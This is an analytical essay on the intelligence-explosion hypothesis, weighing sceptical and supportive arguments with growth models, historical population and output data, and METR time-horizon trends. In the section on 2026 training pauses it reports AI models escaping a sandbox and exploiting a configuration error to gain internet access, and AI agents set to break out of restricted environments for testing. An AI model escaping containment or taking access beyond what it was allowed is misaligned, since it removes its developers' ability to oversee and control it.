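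The upper limit of growth is sometimes easier to estimate than the point when growth will start to slow. A disease can't infect more people than there are, even if no one knows when it will peak. Similarly, engineers could estimate the most computation a given stock of chips could perform without knowing when AI would reach that limit. The limit would apply to one surge, but not to what might follow if the AI designed better chips.

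## The case that no explosion is coming

Sceptics think that AI progress will reach its limits early, or that the feedback is too weak to set off a surge at all. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gives the fullest version of the case in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants two points that other critics dispute: that general intelligence is a coherent idea, and that machines may approach the human level. He challenges the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is far beyond the human range. He argues that the people who predict this need to provide strong evidence and haven't done so, though he doesn't call it physically impossible.

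### The burden of proof

Thorstad calls the claim of sustained acceleration extraordinary, meaning that it has a low prior probability. To reach even odds, someone who starts by giving it a 1% chance needs evidence that is 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A period of rapid growth is not strong enough evidence, because rapid growth usually ends. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a well-known model from 1960, it reached infinity in 2026. It is now 2026, and demographers expect population to peak at around 11 billion.

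The more growth a claim requires, the lower its prior should be. Thorstad argues against writers who expect machines at least a hundred times as intelligent as people, or as far above people as people are above mice. Many of the models in earlier sections predict less extreme growth. A decade of AI progress in a single year would be alarming, and it requires neither infinite growth nor machines that intelligent. Thorstad sets aside some weaker economic claims as contentious but worth serious attention, so this objection gives little reason to doubt a moderate acceleration.

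### Harder ideas

Thorstad also argues that AI research will suffer from the diminishing returns that economists find in other fields. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Moore's Law held from 1971 to 2014 even though the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, because companies kept spending more on the research. AI might learn what is already known more easily than people do, but Thorstad thinks it would face the same shortage of easy discoveries.

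He uses the chip figures against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a simple model of takeoff. In the model, the rate of improvement in AI equals the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the effort a given improvement takes. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence, I, and recalcitrance falls as 1/I, then dI/dt is proportional to I², which produces hyperbolic growth. Bostrom's evidence for falling recalcitrance was that computing capacity had doubled every 18 months on roughly constant effort, but the chip figures show that the effort was not constant.

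This objection is sound, but correcting the mistake weakens Bostrom's model less than one might expect. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. If research effort rose eighteenfold over that period, each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. If AI did the research, and each doubling of chip capacity also doubled the AI workforce, effort would rise by 100 per cent with each doubling while the difficulty rose by 14 per cent. Bostrom's exponent would drop from 2 to about 1.8, before allowing for duplicated effort or the years it takes to build a chip factory.

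Thorstad warns that even a small loss of research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. That is true, but the number of researchers also compounds. To rule out an explosion, the productivity loss has to outweigh the added researchers, which is the threshold condition again. Thorstad doesn't try to show that it would.

### More computing without more intelligence

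Thorstad also replies to Bostrom that better chips don't make computers proportionately more intelligent. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. If intelligence responds to computing power in the same way, even exponential growth in intelligence would need super-exponential growth in computing power.

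The computer scientist Ed Felten, writing in January 2018 for Princeton's CITP, a centre for technology policy, put a similar thought into an equation. Chess programs had improved along a nearly straight line for over thirty years, measured in Elo points, while their hardware and algorithms both improved exponentially. Felten asks what would follow if designing machines were like playing chess, so that a machine's skill as a designer rose only with the logarithm of its intelligence. Then

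dI/dt = log I

and after a long time T, intelligence has grown roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line. Starting at I = 2.7, where the logarithm is 1, intelligence takes about 176 units of time to reach 1,000. If design skill rose in proportion to intelligence, from the same starting speed, it would take 16.

Felten finds it "very plausible" that machine design has diminishing returns of this kind, but admits that nobody can know for sure. He rightly thinks this possibility undermines Good's "unquestionably". He also thinks it puts the burden of proof on people who expect an explosion.

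The argument is weaker as a forecast. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the straight line partly reflects the choice of unit. The equation also requires that a designer of a given skill adds a fixed amount to intelligence each year. If the designer adds a fixed percentage instead, the same assumption about chess gives dI/dt = I log I, whose solution outgrows every exponential. The history of chips looks more like fixed-percentage growth, since human designers, whose brains stayed the same, delivered fairly steady percentage gains for decades. But by the end those gains took eighteen times as much effort, so history doesn't fully support that assumption either. Felten's slow growth therefore comes as much from his assumption about what a designer adds as from the chess record.

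A different reply, which works against both Felten and Thorstad, is that research can speed up through more AI researchers as well as cleverer ones. If algorithmic efficiency rose a billionfold, and each doubling raised an AI system's ability by one equal step, its ability would rise by only thirty steps. Thorstad could then fairly deny that anything had become vastly more intelligent. But the same chips would run a billion times as many AI researchers. The objection is therefore strong against an explosion of intelligence, though much weaker against an explosion of research labour.

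Felten adds that a ten-billion-fold improvement in computing has not fundamentally changed human life, because each doubling does less than the last for things people care about, such as health. This is a good reason not to equate capability with benefit, but the argument is weaker for a world in which computers also do the medical research.

### Loops that never ran away

One argument against an explosion is that existing feedback loops haven't produced one. Steve Newman's essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, written in the days of GPT-4, begins with a company that reinvests its profits in research. The company spends $10 million a year making widgets, then spends $5 million to find a process that is 3 per cent more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself and can't fund an accelerating loop. Newman also notes that teachers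 teach the next generation of teachers, yet the quality of teaching hasn't grown explosively. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, quotes the writer Ramez Naam on Intel, whose engineers design new chips using software that runs on the company's own faster chips.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, made the same point in 2017 with factory robots, empires and personal investments. Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded. He argued that positive feedback loops run at very different speeds, and that nobody would judge the safety of a nuclear weapon, which is also such a loop, from the growth of a savings account.

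A better answer may be that people have been part of all of these loops. Intel's software did some of the design work, but engineers did the rest at a human pace. In the models with partial automation, such a loop stays below the threshold, perhaps for decades, until machines do enough of the work. Both sides would therefore have predicted Intel's record. It is evidence against the claim that all feedback explodes, but hardly any evidence against an explosion once AI replaces the engineers.

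Newman roughly estimates that AI able to match people at every part of AI research would provide about a hundred times the present workforce. But those researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips for testing their ideas. He cites an estimate that staff account for only 18 per cent of the cost of training a leading model, and hardware for most of the rest. He can imagine AI doubling the pace of progress for several years, or only maintaining the old pace. He thinks a rapid acceleration within months or years is conceivable if AI became much better than the best researchers. As his title suggests, he argues only that the explosion might never happen.

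Thorstad argues more firmly that a single bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process, and he lists several that AI could not easily speed up, such as mining materials, building factories and generating power. Yudkowsky replies that people usually find ways around a shortage, which is why the world economy kept growing instead of running out of wheat in 1200. He still accepts that bottlenecks slow progress. He guesses that progress might speed up by a factor of 50 if AI researchers could think a thousand times as fast, with no new experiments in physics or biology.

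Newman guesses that research would speed up by a factor of 2, and Yudkowsky guesses 50, which would fit a year's progress into about a week. They imagine different workforces, but the gap still shows how much the speedup depends on how far research slows when experiments are short of computing power. Measuring that slowdown would be more useful than either guess.

Newman also suggests what to watch:

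- whether capabilities keep improving when research spending stops rising
- whether AI moves from routine coding to designing training methods
- whether the best models still depend on data from people
- whether AI researchers stay cheaper to run than human ones

Some of his evidence is out of date. He saw AI doing routine coding and helping to prepare data. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic's policies, reports that by November 2026 the company's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its systems. That figure doesn't measure how much of the code required research judgement.

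### Intelligence and its environment

Chollet's main objection is that the idea of a mind improving itself is mistaken. He argues that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, tools and a culture as well as a brain, so an engineer couldn't increase it just by improving the brain. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would have met few problems that stretched her, and people with very high IQs today don't take over the world. Chollet argues that civilisation as a whole will build superhuman AI, and that no single machine will then be able to outdo civilisation at building the next one.

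He supports this with the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky replies convincingly that nearly all of those possible problems are pure noise, while the real world is full of regularities. His example is a rule for predicting coin flips. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the chance of heads on the next flip at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so 150 heads and 75 tails give about two-thirds. The rule gains nothing on a fair coin, but it soon does well on almost any biased one. A person can do better still by noticing, for example, that heads and tails strictly alternate. Some methods are more general than others in any world with patterns, and the idea of general intelligence requires only that.

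The argument from gifted people is also weak. Human brains are similar in size and design, so we can infer little from the differences between people about what a very different machine could do. Similarly, nobody in 1900 could have inferred that humans would never build a rocket from the fact that chimpanzees hadn't.

Chollet's claim that the environment limits the pace of self-improvement is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky accepts that any mind needs some experience but denies that it necessarily needs a lot. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, learned Go by playing against itself and surpassed all human knowledge of the game in three days. But a computer can simulate the whole environment of Go, playing games quickly and scoring each one without error. By contrast, somebody has to carry out a drug trial or a large training run to learn its result. Chollet's objection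 therefore holds only as a limit on speed. A self-improving AI would have to wait for results from its environment, which would set a minimum generation time. By Ord's argument, such a minimum rules out literally infinite growth but still allows enormous growth.

Chollet also claims that science has progressed only linearly, with no more achieved in physics between 1950 and 2000 than in the fifty years before. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science but blames human bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect to slow down a single AI. He gives no evidence that bureaucracy is the cause. If the real cause is that discoveries have become harder to make, AI would face the same difficulty.

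### How high the ceilings are

Every writer in this dispute accepts that growth would end somewhere. The table shows where it might end, drawing on Thorstad, Newman and the ceilings Ord lists.

| Ceiling | Why growth might stop there | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning itself | Each advance may require a mind to connect more facts in subtler ways, and no mind can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Nothing, if the limit is real |
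| Resources | Energy, materials and capital run short | More mines, power stations and investment, all of which take time |
| Hardware | Transistors are nearing the size of atoms, and dense chips overheat | A different kind of chip |
| Method | Language models level off before they can do research unaided | A new approach to building AI |
| Data | Human writing runs out, and may not carry a system past human ability | Data that AI systems generate, and experiments |

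Newman compares the limit on reasoning to the difficulty of leaving a planet. Rockets can barely reach orbit from Earth, and if Earth were moderately larger they almost certainly could not. Complexity might limit minds above the human level in the same way. He also expected language models to level off well below superhuman ability until developers gave them memory and a way to explore a problem step by step. Developers have since done some of both, which fits his forecast of a series of S-curves and also shows how quickly they can overcome a limit set by their methods.

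The usual reply is that even if self-improvement has a limit, the limit could be dangerously high, and sceptics rarely say how high they think it is. Yudkowsky calls the mistake "bounded, therefore harmless". A supernova's heat is finite, for example, but a fireproof suit wouldn't protect anyone near it.

Some physical limits can be estimated roughly. Thorstad reports that the best chips use transistors about ten atoms across. If engineers could shrink them to a single atom, a flat chip would hold a hundred times as many, which is between six and seven further doublings. That limit is low, but engineers could also stack chips, build more of them or run better algorithms on the same ones. Energy looks less restrictive in principle. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence is physically possible on a tiny fraction of a data centre's power, even if today's chips need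 much more.

A ceiling can prevent an explosion only if it lies close to the point where AI takes over its own research. The limits in the table are all real possibilities, but neither Thorstad nor Newman shows that any of them lies that close.

### Whether people keep supplying it

The remaining objection is that runaway self-improvement isn't politically inevitable, because people still buy the chips and approve the training runs. In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, the constant k covers everything that people provide, including computing power, money and permission. People can change these, so k is a function of time. A then reaches infinity only if k, added up over time, reaches A₀^(1−p)/(p − 1).

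With p = 2 and a starting level of 1, that total is 1. If k stays at 1 a year, the singularity arrives after one year. If people withdraw support so that k halves every nine months, it arrives after about 2.8 years. If k halves every seven months, it never arrives, and A levels off at about 6.3. Even a strongly hyperbolic process therefore levels off if people withdraw support quickly enough. A temporary pause, during which k falls to zero before returning to its old value, only delays the singularity by the length of the pause.

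The pauses of 2026 have been temporary. In August OpenAI paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). In September another of its models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, repaired the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, in a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

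Anthropic's delay is longer and did not follow an accident. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next flagship model from November to January to improve the model's security and alignment. The delay will last at least six weeks, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei will extend it if he isn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continue, and he concedes that they will make up part of the lost time.

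These decisions show that a leading company can stop its most important work for weeks and survive, so competition does not make all restraint impossible. The decisions are weak evidence that companies could hold back for years, because OpenAI's September pause ended as soon as it had made its repairs, and Anthropic already has a provisional date for restarting.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They say the world lacks the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They don't ask for a pause. They write that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. This is Vinge's argument from rivalry, except that the signatories treat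 the rivalry as a problem that governments could solve.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. The pressure to move quickly remained, and Freedom Bunker counts four new Gemini models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. It also reports Amodei's view that six weeks is a "very substantial" delay, because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

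The US government has not taken up the request to slow down either. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, the Chinese edition of the same article, describes President Trump as sceptical of the calls for a slower pace. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, also disagrees with those calls, and his company would sell fewer chips if developers trained fewer models. Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to slow down might break the rules against cartels. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

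AI laboratories also have financial reasons to slow down. The same article quotes the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who thinks a slower pace would suit them because each new model costs far more than the last. Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. A broker also recommended the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, but they clearly didn't panic.

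Two proposals from 30 November would change the growth curve for longer than a pause does. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want a deliberate limit on how far a superintelligence may exceed people, which developers could raise step by step as safety methods improved. They don't specify the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. They would measure a model's intelligence partly by how well it predicts text, though Pachocki admits that laboratories calculate this score differently.

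Amodei proposes a law against using a much more capable new model to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, a wait that a regulator could extend. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety work. In the terms of Ord's theorem, such a wait is a minimum generation time set by people. If each new model doubled capability and every other step took no time, a 14-day wait would be a loose limit, allowing 26 rounds a year and 67-million-fold growth. A 60-day wait would allow six rounds and 64-fold growth. A 90-day wait would be fairly tight, allowing four rounds and 16-fold growth.

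The calculation holds only if every important improvement comes through a new model, but researchers could keep using an older model to write better scaffolding or find better algorithms during the wait. A critic quoted by Freedom Bunker objects that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulators in check, and that the largest companies would end up writing the rules. An American law would also leave Chinese developers free to continue. If Amodei's estimate of how far behind they are is right, they wouldn't catch up during a single 90-day wait, but they might over a year of such waits, unless China adopted the same rule.

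## What past growth and AI trend lines show

Both sides cite history: Thorstad uses world population as an example of rapid growth that ended, while Erdil took his growth exponent from the history of the world economy. If people and their ideas have grown hyperbolically, that is some reason to expect the same of AI systems that do the same work. People first looked for hyperbolic growth in population and output because those estimates go back thousands of years, while records of AI progress cover only a few.

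### The population formula of 1960

Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets crowded. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that people might be an exception. People communicate, so they can cooperate against nature, and a larger population may do this better than a small one. The growth rate would then rise with population. To test the idea, the three, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, gathered 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Their best fit was

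N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t is the year. This is almost exactly the growth equation with p = 2, so each doubling takes about half the time that remains. Population becomes infinite at 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026, with a margin of five and a half years either way. The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7 per cent. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

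The formula gives 205 billion people at the start of 2026. United Nations projections put the actual population at about 8.3 billion on 13 November of that year. The table compares the formula with actual population figures, which come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) up to 1990 and from the United Nations after that.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula's yearly growth over the next decade | Actual yearly growth over the next decade |
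|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 8.9% | 1.2% |

In the 1960s, population grew faster than the formula predicted. Its growth rate peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and has since halved, while the formula's rate kept climbing and overtook it in the 1970s. By then population had built up a lead, so the total stayed above the formula's curve for another two decades. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. During those two decades, anyone who checked only the total would have thought the formula still worked, even though growth had fallen behind it.

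### Why population left the curve

Kremer gives a more precise reason why a larger population might grow faster. Suppose each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. The growth rate of technology, A, is then proportional to population:

(dA/dt)/A = gN

where g is each person's inventiveness. Suppose also that population always rises until income per head is back at subsistence. Output is A × N^α, where α is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed, so income per head is A/N^(1−α). For income to stay constant, population has to grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Combining the two assumptions gives

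(dN/dt)/N = gN/(1−α)

Multiplying both sides by N gives the growth equation with p = 2, as in the 1960 formula. Growth can stay hyperbolic even if discoveries get harder. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, Kremer's exponent falls only to about 1.67.

Kremer's data run from a million years BC to 1990. Between 10,000 BC and 1960, population rose about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold, so the growth rate rose nearly in proportion to population. The relationship is much weaker in the middle of the record. From 1000 to 500 BC, population grew by 0.14 per cent a year from a base of 50 million, and no later period in his table exceeded that rate until after AD 1000, when there were five times as many people. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another before modern times, and found that those that started with more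 people had faster technological change and population growth. This supports his mechanism better than another fit to world population would, because it tests a separate prediction.

The model assumes that extra output produces extra inventors in proportion. That stopped being true once incomes rose well above subsistence, because people had smaller families. Worldwide, the average fell from about five births per woman in the early 1950s to about two and a half in the late 2010s. A common explanation is that better technology makes education more valuable, so parents invest more in fewer children. AI could restore the link between output and inventors, since a company can spend its revenue on more AI systems that do research, but two thousand years of population estimates don't show how productive those systems would be.

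### Roodman's alternative histories

World output has kept closer to its old curve than population has, because income per head rose as population growth slowed. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted an equation to estimates of output since 10,000 BC. Written informally, it is

growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ + random shocks

where Y is world output, s and B determine how growth responds to the size of the economy, and δ is a steady loss or gain. A positive B means a growth exponent of 1 + B. The shocks matter because history is full of them, and a plague or an early invention changes everything that follows. In one simulated history the economy takes off by 3000 BC, while in others it still hasn't by AD 5000.

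Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The median simulated path from 2019 reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either side. He had hoped that randomness would make infinity possible but not certain, but if the equation is correct, the chance of never reaching it is about 1 in 10^69.

The date is less stable than that range suggests. Two versions that use data back to a million years BC give medians of 2041 and 2060, and the same method applied to population gives 2175. When Roodman stopped his preferred series in 2000, the median was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data made the predicted date of infinite output 16 years later. An older set of output estimates by the economist Brad De Long, also stopped in 2000, gives a median of 2022, which has already passed.

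Roodman checked where the equation goes wrong. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its simulated paths. When he repeated the test for the next two data points, 1870 and 1913, output was again above the 90th percentile, while every point since 1990 has been low. Random errors would not cluster like this. Growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the long-run curve predicted, and recent growth has been slower.

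Doubling times show the same pattern more simply. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in *Hyperbolic growth*, lists how long each doubling of world output took from AD 0 to 1975: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that was taking even longer. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that growth over the last half-century has lagged far behind the long-run trend.

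Roodman still thinks economists should take the acceleration seriously, because it follows from ordinary growth theory. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* he imagines an economy that starts with one unit each of technology, labour, capital and skills, and produces one unit of output. If every input doubles, output quadruples, because there is twice as much labour, capital and skill, and better technology makes each unit twice as productive. If that output then adds four units to every input, each input rises from 2 to 6 and output rises from 4 to 36. With technology fixed at 1, output would only have gone from 1 to 2 to 4. Standard models avoid this explosive growth by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. Their steady growth is therefore an assumption, though two centuries of fairly steady growth per head in the United States are a good reason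 to make it.

### A series of faster eras

Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, fits two million years of output with three exponentials, which he calls hunting, farming and industry, instead of one hyperbola. Output doubled roughly every 200,000 years or more under hunting and every 900 years under farming, and it has doubled about every 15 years under industry. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson estimates that the transition to industry is unfinished and that the doubling time is heading towards six years.

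Hanson then asks how fast a fourth era would grow if it resembled the earlier ones. Industry grows 60 times as fast as farming if it doubles output every 15 years, and 150 times as fast if it doubles output every six. Another speed-up of the same size would cut the doubling time to three months or about two weeks, respectively. Hanson's summary in *Testing My Growth Model* is that within a century or so the economy will switch, in under five years, to doubling every month or faster. He rightly says that the pattern only "weakly" suggests this. The pattern rests on two transitions, and the data on the first are very rough.

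In Hanson's model, an endless series of eras would produce a singularity, though no single era has one. Each era multiplied output by a few hundred, which is about eight doublings. If the next era doubled output every two weeks, it would last about four months, and an era a hundred times faster would last a little over a day. If eras kept shortening like this, their lengths would add up to a finite time, so the series would meet Ord's Zeno condition. Over the next few decades, though, the two models differ in how much warning there would be. Hyperbolic growth speeds up gradually, so an economy that has not begun to accelerate is still some way from the singularity, whereas Hanson's model allows decades of steady growth and then a sudden change.

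### How good the early data are

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts that anyone can tell these accounts apart. Most population figures before modern times are guesses. He notes in the comments on the essay that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 per cent. Garfinkel ran a regression on the population series up to 1700 to estimate how strongly growth depended on population size. His confidence interval for the growth exponent was about 0.8 to 1.5, which includes 1, the value for ordinary exponential growth, but excludes 2, the value in the 1960 formula. He adds that this result hardly matters if the data are unreliable.

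Christiano's reply avoids the regression. Population grew about fivefold between AD 0 and 1700. At that rate it would have grown 13,000-fold in the 10,000 years before, but in Kremer's table it grew only about 40-fold, so growth must have sped up at some point. However, the comparison is very sensitive to the early figures. Christiano points out that if population had only doubled between AD 0 and 1500, the same calculation would give about 100-fold for the earlier period, which is not so far from Kremer's 40-fold.

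Growth can also speed up without being hyperbolic. Garfinkel thinks farming could have raised growth to a new level, where it stayed until fossil fuels, science and modern institutions raised it again. Roodman objected that Garfinkel's essay mostly tests whether the growth rate is proportional to output, an exponent of 2, when any exponent above 1 is enough for a singularity. That correction is fair, but an interval from 0.8 to 1.5 includes exponents both above and below 1, and Roodman himself accepts that the accelerations may have come in episodes, all of which might be over.

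### Doublings that keep getting shorter

AI researchers have better data than historians but a much shorter record. Many forecasts extrapolate METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50 per cent success rate. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, included the best-known forecast to use a hyperbola. Under one option in its model, each doubling of the time horizon took 10 per cent less time than the last.

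If the first doubling takes a time T, all the doublings together take

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …)

If S is the sum in brackets, multiplying it by 0.9 gives the same series without its first term, so 0.9S = S − 1 and S = 10. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time, or 40 months if the first doubling takes four months. The growth exponent is about 1.15, since 2^(−0.15) ≈ 0.9.

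The starting horizon does not appear in the sum, so an AI system that began with a horizon of one second would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that began with an hour. One of the main objections in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, was that the choice of curve forced an early date almost regardless of what AI could do at the start. Titotal also argued that the curve matched METR's older data poorly and that the reasons for choosing it were weak.

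Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model. But he still expected time horizons to grow faster than exponentially eventually, because an AI that could match people at tasks of any length would have no upper limit on its horizon. That is a reasonable argument that the horizon could become infinite, though this would only mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test. It is not a reason to assume that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, or that the shortening begins now. If each doubling were 5 per cent shorter, the horizon would become infinite after twenty times as long as the first doubling takes, and at 1 per cent it would take a hundred times as long.

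### METR's latest readings

The table compares METR's estimates with two curves that start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 with a time horizon of one hour. One curve doubles every 3.3 months. On the other, the first doubling takes 3.8 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Both curves are illustrations, with doubling times chosen to fit the estimates.

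| Model | Months after February 2025 | METR's estimate (hours) | Constant doubling time (hours) | Shrinking doubling time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.5 | about 12 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 13 | at least 16 | 15 | 16 |

The time-horizon estimates for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026, and a correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. An exponential curve and a hyperbolic curve fit about equally well, but only the hyperbolic one reaches infinity at a finite date, April 2028.

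The curves separate later, and by February 2027 the constant doubling time gives a horizon of about 155 hours while the shrinking one gives about 710. But METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The tasks therefore stop giving reliable measurements just before the two curves become easy to tell apart, and longer tasks take longer to write and to time with human volunteers.

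METR's doubling times seem to show acceleration. In the January analysis, the horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Hyperbolic growth would produce this pattern, but so would steady exponential growth that switched to a faster rate once, around 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length. Later estimates put the doubling time at about four months, which doesn't suggest that it has kept shrinking.

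### An S-curve that failed

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, an early 2026 paper by a team from the Wharton School, a business school in Pennsylvania, instead fitted an S-curve to the same METR series and concluded that the curve's inflection point had already passed. The paper also contains the model of several S-curves multiplied together. Its stated aim was to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and it did not offer the S-curve as a firm prediction.

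The next model came out well above the paper's curve, as the blogger Scott Alexander recounts in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). An ordinary S-curve measured in hours has its inflection point at half its ceiling, so if growth had already passed that point when the longest horizon was about five hours, the ceiling could not be much above ten. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both exceeded that within months. Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, compares the paper to official forecasts that predicted year after year that solar power was about to level off.

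He recommends Lindy's law for anyone who doesn't understand what drives a trend. Under this rule of thumb, a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. In the rule's simplest form, a trend that has lasted for a time a has a b/(a + b) chance of ending within a further time b. AI's rapid progress since 2019 would then have an even chance of lasting another seven years, and a 2/9 (22 per cent) chance of ending within two.

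The population formula is a good test of Lindy's law. By 1960 it had fitted the data for 1,960 years, so the law implied a less than 1 per cent chance that it would fail within fifteen years, yet it failed in about that time. If age is measured in doublings instead of years, the chance of failing that soon rises to about 9 per cent, because population had doubled about four times since AD 1 and did less than half of another doubling before growth fell behind the formula. Lindy's law is a sensible guard against declaring a plateau every year, but its odds depend on how the age of a trend is measured, and it does not indicate whether the trend is exponential or hyperbolic.

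### A hyperbola in the wrong place

The programmer Cam Pedersen fitted hyperbolas to five AI series in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026), a half-joking post with a countdown to a date in 2034. The series were scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge), the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that a dollar buys, the gaps between major model releases, the share of code written with the assistant Copilot, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. For each he used

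y = k/(t* − t) + c

where t* is the date of the infinity, and k and c adjust the curve's size and height.

When Pedersen searched for one date that fit all five series, the best fit was always the latest date he allowed. A hyperbola is nearly straight long before the date when it goes to infinity, and a straight line fits most noisy series well enough, so a careless search will return the end of its range as the date of the singularity. He then checked which series fit a hyperbola with a particular date better than one with any later date, and only the count of papers did. Without that series, he would have had no date, so when a reader found three wrong MMLU scores, correcting them didn't change the countdown by even a millisecond.

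Pedersen concludes, jokingly, that machines are improving steadily while people's excitement about them shows runaway growth. His data can't support the claim about machines. An MMLU score can't exceed 100 per cent, so it could never approach infinity however capable the models became. He took the logarithm of tokens per dollar before fitting, so the straight line he found is an exponential in the original units. The Copilot series has only two points, so many different curves can fit it exactly. Papers on "emergent" behaviour may be multiplying because the word is in fashion.

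### What a fit can settle without a mechanism

A single exponential still describes the last 12,000 years of world output very poorly, and Roodman's tests reject it. A model that fits well can also help show when something has changed, as the cluster of high readings in the nineteenth century does, provided the modeller says in advance how large and how random the errors should be. Roodman stresses this condition in his reply to Garfinkel, remarking that without it one could fit the Manhattan skyline to population and blame every mismatch on noise.

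A curve fitted to past growth can't determine what happens outside the range of the data, because different mechanisms can produce the same past. Roodman demonstrates this by adding to his own model a stock of natural resources, which sunlight slowly replenishes and economic activity depletes. The simulated economy still grows slowly for centuries and then accelerates, about a thousand years sooner than it did without the resources. But as output soars, resources collapse, and output falls almost to nothing. Until just before that fall, data from the simulation would have been excellent evidence for a hyperbola.

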